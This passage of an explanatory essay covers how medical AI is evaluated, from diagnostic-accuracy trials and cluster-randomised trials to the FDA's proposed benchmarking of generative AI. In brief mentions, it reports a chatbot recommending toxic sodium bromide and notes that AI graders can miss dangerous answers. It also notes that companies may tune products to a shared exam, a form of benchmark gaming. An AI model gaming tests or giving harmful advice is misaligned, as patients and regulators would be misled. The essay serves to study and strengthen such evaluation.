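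In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye completed a four-hour course, then took two pictures of each eye. The software showed within seconds whether the pictures were good enough. After three failed attempts, staff dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. The software then reported whether it had detected more than mild disease.

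Next, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's answer. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, so an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient and kept the results from the company until the end.

To pass, the software needed confidence intervals entirely above 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The researchers chose the sample size assuming that the true figures were at least 85% and 82.5%. The paper's abstract presents these higher numbers as the thresholds the software exceeded, but for sensitivity only the point estimate was above 85%, not the whole confidence interval.

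| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Interval had to lie above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, including 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight. Another 33 people had no result because their pictures were never good enough, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity falls to 83.2%. A further 40 people had no grade from Wisconsin. Even if the software was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would be 80.7% and it would still pass.

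Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more cases, and they corrected the specificity for this. Of the 500 people in the analysis who were recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 69% of the software's flags would be correct.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on stored images, so the share of cases missed was about four times as high in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. In the laboratory study, the experts who set the reference standard had only the images given to the software, while in the clinics they had wider and better images, which showed disease that the software's images did not. The clinic patients were also a less selected group.

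The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first diagnostic AI whose result needs no clinician's interpretation. An accuracy study was a reasonable basis for this because no doctor reads the images, so a doctor's reaction can't distort the result, and earlier research had already established that finding and treating retinopathy early saves sight. It is less certain that patients will take the test and then see a specialist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in the later ACCESS trial, which assigned patients at random, an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. That answers only part of the question, because completing a test doesn't ensure that a patient keeps their sight.

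The product is now called LumineticsCore, and more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Studies of this kind have become common for eye software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of a handheld successor at eight primary care sites. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a rival, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

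### Comparing a hospital with its own past

Once clinicians see the output, researchers need a baseline for the results, and the cheapest is the period before the software was introduced. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* used this baseline in a region whose hospitals all adopted a stroke tool at the same time. Several important steps in care became faster, but patients' recovery did not measurably improve. The researchers knew of no other region-wide change in those years, but without a control group they could not confirm that there was none.

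Suppose a hospital's average time to stroke treatment falls from 60 minutes to 50 after it buys the software. Over the same months, the average at a neighbouring hospital without the software falls from 60 to 53 because ambulance crews have started phoning ahead. The software may then account for only three of the ten minutes saved at the first hospital, which that hospital's figures alone would not show.

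A before-and-after comparison can show a large, immediate change, such as a halving of reading time, or check that a new product hasn't disrupted a department. It is poor evidence for small changes in patient outcomes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's breast screening programme found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before introducing AI and 8.2 after, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The figures are encouraging, but the women, the radiologists or the equipment may also have changed.

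### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

Random assignment deals with this problem because both groups receive care from the same ambulance crews over the same months. Researchers must then decide what to assign.

Assigning individual patients is the most efficient choice, and it suits software that handles each case separately, such as a program that scores mammograms. It works less well for software that advises clinicians. A doctor who has seen the software flag a subtle sign may later look for that sign in control patients, which makes the two groups more alike and causes the trial to understate the benefit. Assigning clinicians instead of patients helps, unless they discuss cases or share patients. Some tools change how a whole ward works. The nurses who made Sepsis Watch effective could hardly have followed up warnings for half of the patients without applying what they learned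 to the other half. For tools like these, researchers may need to assign whole hospitals or practices.

This has a price, because patients at one site tend to resemble each other and so each adds less information. Statisticians multiply the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sites. The planners of TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope, expected about 60 examined patients in each of 200 practices and a ρ of 0.01. The multiplier is then 1.59, so 12,000 patients provide about as much information as 7,500 assigned individually. With 1,000 patients per practice it would be about 11. Adding practices therefore helps much more than adding patients at the same practices.

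### An accurate stethoscope that most practices hardly used

The TRICORDER stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three programs check these for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm and faulty valves. In a US study of 2,960 adults, the program for weak pumping had an AUC of 0.85, and 98% of the people it classed as normal did not have the condition, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*.

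In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 practices, with about 1.5 million registered patients, either to receive the stethoscopes and training (96 practices) or to serve as controls. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records was 0.94 times the rate in the control practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Giving clinicians the stethoscope did not help them find more heart failure, and the interval excludes an increase of more than about 2%.

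The main reason was that most practices hardly used it. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. One of the lead researchers explained that it added steps to each appointment and connected poorly with electronic records. False alarms probably also discouraged use, since two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

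Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) anticipated the risk of low use, and their trial protocol set a warning level of five recordings a month per practice, averaged across practices. The average over the year was about 11, but a minority of keen practices presumably made most of the recordings.

Patients whom doctors examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to get a new heart failure diagnosis as those they did not. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf presents this as a sign that the device performed well. This is weak evidence, because doctors chose whom to examine and would naturally listen to the hearts of people who were short of breath. But the trial doesn't rule out a benefit either. Clinicians made 12,725 recordings among 701,933 registered patients, fewer than one for every 50. If the device had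 doubled the chance of diagnosis for everyone examined, and those people had average risk, total diagnoses would have risen by less than 2%. The stethoscope may help a doctor who uses it, but a health service still has good reason to hesitate before buying thousands of them.

An earlier trial with a similar aim had a better result. Researchers assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to usual care or to a program that analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients in the program group and 1.6% in the usual care group, as *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports. The program used ECGs that doctors had ordered anyway, so nobody had to use a new device.

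*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that results favoured the AI in 74% of them. Among tools that predict risk or support decisions, those with disappointing results often delivered their output as an alert that interrupted the clinician and required a response.

### How many people an outcome trial needs

Patient outcomes are often rare, and rare outcomes require enormous trials. Take interval cancers, the breast cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. Suppose researchers want to know whether software reduces them from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 women. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and they accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists. The number of women in each group is

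n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.0016 × 0.9984) / (0.002 − 0.0016)² ≈ 176,000

The trial therefore needs about 352,000 women in total, of whom only about 630 would have an interval cancer. If the software reduced the rate only to 1.8 per 1,000, the trial would need about 743,000 women in each group.

Researchers can run a smaller trial by counting a more common surrogate outcome instead. They need about 45,000 women per group to detect a rise in cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and they get the result within weeks instead of two years. But some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so researchers can't tell from the detection rate alone whether women are better off.

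The LungIMPACT trial is another example of a misleading surrogate. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, describes it as the largest of its kind. Software moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue at five English hospital trusts. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But the 13 hours saved were small compared with the median wait for a CT scan, which was 53 days in both groups. The 558 patients who had lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with the software and 46 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

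An interim analysis had looked more promising. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported a median wait for CT of 27 days instead of 32. After the full results, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advised against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting.

Researchers can also run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is not much worse than the old one. They choose a margin in advance, and the method passes if the confidence interval excludes any harm larger than that margin. This design suits software whose main attraction is saving work.

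Such trials aren't necessarily smaller, because their size depends on the margin. If the true rate is 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 with both methods, ruling out an increase of 0.4 takes about 196,000 women per group, more than the trial above. Ruling out an increase of 1.0 takes about 31,000 per group, but only because the researchers accept that the trial could miss a larger harm. How much harm to risk missing in order to save radiologists' time is a value judgement.

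### The MASAI trial

The largest completed trial of AI in breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used a non-inferiority design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

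*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
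| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI method would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with the other method, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. If the two methods were exactly equal, the AI method would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing in a trial of this size. It passed either because the women in its group had fewer interval cancers by chance or because it really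 does prevent some.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases". Women screened with AI in the trial did have fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduces these cancers. There is firmer evidence that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening and did 44% fewer readings, with practically the same number of false positives.

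The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The other 65 or so might have been found at a later screening, so the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis, or some might never have caused symptoms, so the women were treated unnecessarily. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, although about half of these were of the most aggressive grade. Sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not finding it helps. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would support earlier diagnosis as the explanation.

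For a screening service short of radiologists, MASAI is strong evidence for using AI. The AI method did about as well as two radiologists or better on everything the researchers measured, with a little over half as many readings. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would have taken far more women and many more years. Many Swedish regions have already started to use the method.

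### What researchers have to disclose

Readers can judge a trial of medical AI only if the report describes the software and how people used it. Three guidelines set out what to include: SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for reports of finished trials, and DECIDE-AI for early live evaluation, the small studies in which clinicians first use a product on real patients.

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers must name the version of the software, so that a hospital can tell whether it is buying the product they tested. They must state what data the software needed, what they did when data were missing or of poor quality, and how the output contributed to clinicians' decisions. They must also analyse the software's errors and explain how they identified them, or say why they didn't. SPIRIT-AI requires much the same information before the trial, which makes it harder to drop an analysis later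 because its results are unwelcome. Both guidelines also cover procedures for updating the software, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*.

DECIDE-AI concentrates on the people using the software. Researchers report how often clinicians overruled it, whether they relied on it too much, how it changed their work, and any changes to the product during the study. A small study of this kind before TRICORDER might have shown that the stethoscope slowed appointments down.

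These rules cover only how a trial is reported, so a badly designed trial can follow every one of them. They are still useful to a buyer because they require a report to include two of the things a hospital most needs to know: which version of the system was tested and what errors it made.

### Software that changes during the trial

Screening in the MASAI trial began in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the program, and the manufacturer has since released version 2.1. Critics say that trials are too slow for software, apart from their cost.

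The simplest reply is to test the new version against the old one on stored cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made this comparison for these two versions. The newer one gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, and the two did equally well on interval cancers. In MASAI, two radiologists read the mammograms that got a top score, so the update should send more cancers to two readers. Radiologists might respond differently to the new version, but it would be odd to disregard the trial's results because the program got better at the same task. The argument is much weaker for a complete redesign, which could make different kinds of mistakes.

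Researchers can also allow updates during the trial. TRICORDER's protocol let the organisers supply newer hardware and software after an interim analysis. The trial then tests a service that includes updates, which is what a hospital buys, but nobody can say which version produced the result.

A platform trial tests several products under one organisation with a shared control group, and products can join or leave while it runs. British researchers tested Covid-19 drugs this way. This design avoids setting up a new trial for each product and needs fewer participants. Testing three products separately for the fall in interval cancers described above would take six groups of 176,000 women, or about 1.06 million in total. With a shared control group, it would take four groups, or about 704,000 women. But each product still needs its own 176,000 women and two years of follow-up. Researchers should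 also compare each product only with control patients from the same period, or the comparison will have the same weakness as a before-and-after study.

In 2025 Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu went further and proposed "dynamic deployment", mainly for language models. Developers usually train a model, freeze it and then test it. Under dynamic deployment, the model keeps learning from new data and user feedback while in use, and researchers continuously monitor its performance in an adaptive trial. They evaluate the model, its users and the surrounding workflow as one system.

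Dynamic deployment could work well for frequent, quick results, such as reading times or recall rates, where a few weeks of data would reveal a bad update. It is of little use for interval cancers, because by the time researchers had counted them, the version responsible would be two years out of date. Learning from feedback is also risky when clinicians follow wrong advice, as many radiologists did in the experiments with planted errors, since the model could learn its own mistakes as correct answers. Unless some patients continue to receive care without the software, an improvement over time could have other causes. Dynamic deployment therefore still needs a randomised control group, and measuring slow outcomes requires keeping one version fixed for long enough to count them.

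### Whether the result holds elsewhere

MASAI's four sites were all in one part of Sweden and all used the same product, so its results may not apply elsewhere. Results from other countries are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and detection rose similarly in the Danish programme. Neither study assigned women at random, but different biases would be unlikely to produce similar gains in all three countries.

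A hospital can run its own silent trial to check whether the software reads its images properly and gives its patients sensible scores, which is where the kidney program failed. It is harder to predict from a trial elsewhere how the hospital's staff will respond, so a disappointing result, like a good one, may not be repeated. For example, a practice whose record system worked smoothly with the AI stethoscope might do better than those in TRICORDER.

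A trial's comparison sometimes doesn't apply in another country. MASAI compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists, but in the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The trial therefore can't show whether one radiologist would do better with the software than without it.

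## Testing generative AI, whose answers have no single right form

The tests described so far suit software that gives a narrow answer, such as a flag or a risk score, which researchers can check against a diagnosis. Generative AI writes a new answer to whatever the user types. Someone might tell a chatbot that their chest has felt tight since lunch and ask whether to worry. Many replies would be safe and helpful, many others would be dangerous, and no answer key could list them all.

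The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is the main official US text on how to test these products. The FDA wrote it to collect comments, not as draft or final guidance, and says that it sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

### Why a fixed answer key fails

Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts matter when a patient reports chest pain, such as whether the pain spreads to the arm, they can combine in about a million (2²⁰) ways. Patients can also describe the same facts in different words. The FDA concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

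Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question in 5% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Asking ten times gives about a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and reaching 95% takes 59 runs. Repeated runs show how consistent the software is on one case, but they can't replace testing more cases, just as several images of one patient can't replace images of other patients.

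A generative tool's responses can also drift during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. Testers therefore have to judge whole conversations. They can't simply replay old ones, because a chatbot that asks a different second question will get a different reply from the user.

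Experts may disagree on the best answer. One good doctor might order a blood test today, while another might wait a week. An answer can also be medically correct but fail because the patient can't understand it.

Some failures are hard to anticipate. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride (table salt), a question few testers would have thought to ask. ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. Clinicians who repeated the question got the same suggestion, without a warning.

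### What exam scores leave out

Companies often report how well their models do on medical exams. The best-known test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM answered 67.2% of the questions correctly in late 2022. Its successor scored 86.5% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 96% in 2024.

Scores that close to the maximum are weak evidence of which model is better. In 2024, clinicians who rechecked the MedQA questions for Google researchers judged 7.4% of them unfit because they lacked information, had a wrong answer in the key or allowed more than one reasonable answer. A model that scores above about 93% must be matching the key on some of these flawed questions, perhaps by luck or because it has seen them before.

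Many exam questions are on the internet, where developers collect training text, so models may have memorised the answers. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested for this by replacing the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the original answer should still be able to rule out the other options. All six models scored lower on the changed questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. This suggests that a high score can depend on the familiar form of the question. It doesn't prove that the models had memorised the questions, since ruling out every option is harder than recognising the right one. Newer models may also do better.

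Exams also don't test whether a model can question a patient, pick out the relevant facts and narrow the answer down to a few options, because the exam writer has already done that part of a doctor's work. An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used data from real patients.

The FDA names the same three weaknesses in public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. One remedy is a private exam with new questions. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, reads the FDA's discussion paper as open to an exam shared by all companies, which would let reviewers compare products directly (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). But companies would then have a reason to tune their products to that exam, so whoever ran it would have to keep the questions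 secret and replace them often.

### The two risk axes

The FDA would match the amount of testing to a product's risk, which it rates by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, without directing anyone to act. The next levels are software that directs the user to act, then software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally software that acts alone. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

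| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake, and whether software for generalists carries more risk than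 software for specialists.

Software that sends people for care can delay treatment by sending too few. Sending too many wastes resources, frightens people and leads them to ignore the advice.

### Ten abilities to benchmark

The FDA's proposal has two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the product as users will get it through large numbers of test cases, without involving patients. Testing the underlying language model alone would not be enough, because the company's instructions, data sources and safety filters all change the answers. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would choose the ones that fit its product.

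| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How quickly it sends a worsening patient for help, and whether it reassures too easily |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it into other uses, and whether it refuses reasonable requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
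| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and patients who need different treatment |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, and wording that invites too much trust |
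| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and reading level |
| Agentic conduct | Acting over several steps | Noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

The last element applies to agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For every element, the company would set its methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, as it would for a test on stored X-rays.

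Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a pass mark should come from the product's design requirements, but that the FDA doesn't explain how to write them for software whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of how to test.

### Rubrics and AI graders

Testers usually grade free text with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench, a well-known example released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. An answer's score is its total points, including any negative ones, divided by the highest possible total.

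Suppose a 60-year-old reports a tight chest and sweating, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call emergency services, 5 for explaining the possible causes clearly and 5 for advising rest. An answer that says only to call emergency services scores 10 out of 20, and so does one that explains the causes and advises rest but never mentions emergency services, even though the patient could die without them. An average score can therefore hide the most serious mistakes. Companies can avoid this by making safety-critical criteria pass-or-fail and reporting them separately, which the FDA's separate safety elements would encourage.

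Physicians can't read every answer when there are thousands of them, so a second language model often grades them. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and judges whether the answer meets that criterion. To validate this grader, physicians grade a sample of the answers without seeing its verdicts. HealthBench used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

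But overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose physicians judge 50 of 1,000 answers to be dangerous, and the AI grader catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe ones. It agrees with the physicians on 970 answers, or 97%, but misses 40% of the dangerous ones. Innolitics describes a method that audits an AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, which this grader could meet. Even a grader that labeled every answer safe would agree with the physicians 95% of the time. Evaluators can address this problem by testing the grader like any other diagnostic test, on a sample with plenty of bad answers, and reporting its sensitivity and specificity separately.

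The FDA wants human graders to be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of the underlying model, and it would expect the same of an AI grader. GPT-4.1 would therefore be a poor choice of grader for a product built on an OpenAI model. Two models from one developer may make the same errors, in which case the grader would approve the product's wrong answers.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

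A good benchmark result may not hold up with real users, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the software:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the software on real patients' past messages or records, with some invented cases where data are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the company runs a silent trial on live cases.
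3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the software.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the software's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
5. In a prospective study, which may be randomised, the company follows patients as they use the software or as their clinicians do.

The FDA says not every product would need the fifth form. The order also suits conversational software less well than scans. A chatbot in a silent trial can't ask the patient anything, so it receives only the patient's replies to a nurse's questions. In the third form, actors answer the chatbot's own questions, which shows more about how it takes a history than a silent trial does. But actors follow a script and may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

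When there is no single correct answer, the company needs a benchmark for the software. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is usually the stricter benchmark, because individual clinicians often depart from a consensus. The median clinician is closer to what most patients get now, but the result depends on whether the company chooses generalists or specialists. If clinicians will use the software, it may be fairer to compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't.

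### Test plans for a rash adviser and a chest-pain adviser

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which tests would apply to each part of the grid. Two hypothetical products show what a reasonable plan might look like.

The first is an app that advises adults on treating a poison ivy rash with hydrocortisone cream. It directs the user to act, but a mistake would usually mean a few more days of itching. The main danger is a rash that isn't poison ivy, or one that comes with facial swelling or trouble breathing. The company could benchmark the app on emergencies, scope, knowledge, communication and robustness, and check that it correctly interprets descriptions of rashes on dark skin. It could then run the app on several hundred past messages to pharmacists and have clinicians compare its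 replies with the pharmacists' without knowing which is which, after which a prospective study would add little.

The second product is a chatbot that tells people with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department. Like the rash app, it leaves the decision to the user, but a wrong answer could kill. Suppose the company wants to show that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks. If it misses none in a test with n heart attacks, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the test needs about 300 heart attacks. If the chatbot misses one, the test needs about 475. If 3% of the people who consult it are having a heart attack, finding 300 takes about 10,000 users.

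The company could start with several hundred stored cases of heart attack, running each one many times with different wordings. Actors could then pose as patients who understate their symptoms or mention the important one last. For the prospective study, the company could randomly assign callers to the chatbot or to the usual nurse line. It could then follow up everyone after 30 days, including those told to stay at home, because heart attacks the chatbot missed would otherwise go unrecorded.

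The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no urgent cases. Suppose the other 9,700 users have nothing urgent, and the nurse line would send 20% of them to hospital while the chatbot would send 30%. The chatbot would then cause 970 more unnecessary visits than the nurse line. If the company later let the chatbot call an ambulance itself, the product would also move along the first axis, and the company would have to test what the chatbot does when the call fails.

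### What trials have found so far

The most favourable results come from consultations with actors. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested a conversational program called AMIE. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor playing a patient consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. But typed chat put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they are used to seeing and examining their patients.

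A model that does well when tested alone may help members of the public much less. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and others didn't pick the right suggestion out of the model's reply. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap is large enough that companies should test patient-facing products with members of the public.

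Doctors, too, can lose some of the benefit of an AI model when they use it. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Doctors also follow bad advice, as radiologists did in the experiments with planted errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Their accuracy averaged 84.9% when all the recommendations were sound and 73.3% when three of the six contained deliberate errors.

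Fewer studies take place in working clinics, and they measure different things. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' records during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. They compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The reviewers saw only the records, so better notes may explain some of the gain. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in that group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

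A randomised trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a summary for the doctor. Among 2,069 patients, the average consultation lasted 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 minutes without it. Doctors and patients also rated the visits with PreA more highly. A hospital with long queues would value shorter consultations, but the trial result doesn't show whether the doctors reached better diagnoses.

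In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time spent writing notes by about 10%, while the other made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so low use can weaken a software trial even when the product requires little extra work.

Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring health itself. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot, a generative chatbot for therapy, or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. People on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the chatbot, so some of the difference may come from expectation or attention. Staff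 also watched the conversations and could step in, and a company with a million users might not be able to afford that supervision.

### How far the licensing analogy goes

The FDA says its approach draws on how medicine evaluates and credentials doctors. Examiners can't test medical students on every case they will see, so they test a sample, watch the students practise under supervision and let the profession re-evaluate them later as doctors. The FDA reasons that software with unlimited possible inputs needs a similar process.

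An examiner can infer much more about a doctor from a few hundred questions than the questions test directly. A doctor who can list the causes of chest pain can almost certainly also ask whether the pain spreads to the arm, notice that a dose is ten times too high and recognise a patient who is too frightened to explain clearly, because these abilities come from the same years of training. A language model can have the first ability without the others, and Bean's trial shows how large the gap can be. McCoy, an expert quoted in *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape article, calls this a "fragile frontier", where a model may do extremely well on one test and fail abysmally on another.

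A widely used chatbot's mistakes can also reach more patients than one doctor's. If one doctor in a thousand dangerously misunderstands a drug, the mistake affects that doctor's patients, and a pharmacist or colleague may catch it. If the chatbot makes the same mistake, everyone who asks about the drug may get the same wrong answer, and asking again won't provide an independent second opinion.

The FDA's ten elements test these abilities one by one, so the proposal doesn't assume that they occur together, and the tests can be justified without the analogy to doctors. Lenz makes a related point, that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Testing a sample, the part of the analogy that remains, is sound as long as nobody treats success on one element as evidence about another. The word "competency" makes that mistake easier, particularly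 for a patient who hears that an app has passed the same kind of exam as a doctor.

### Legal doubts and more than 500 comments

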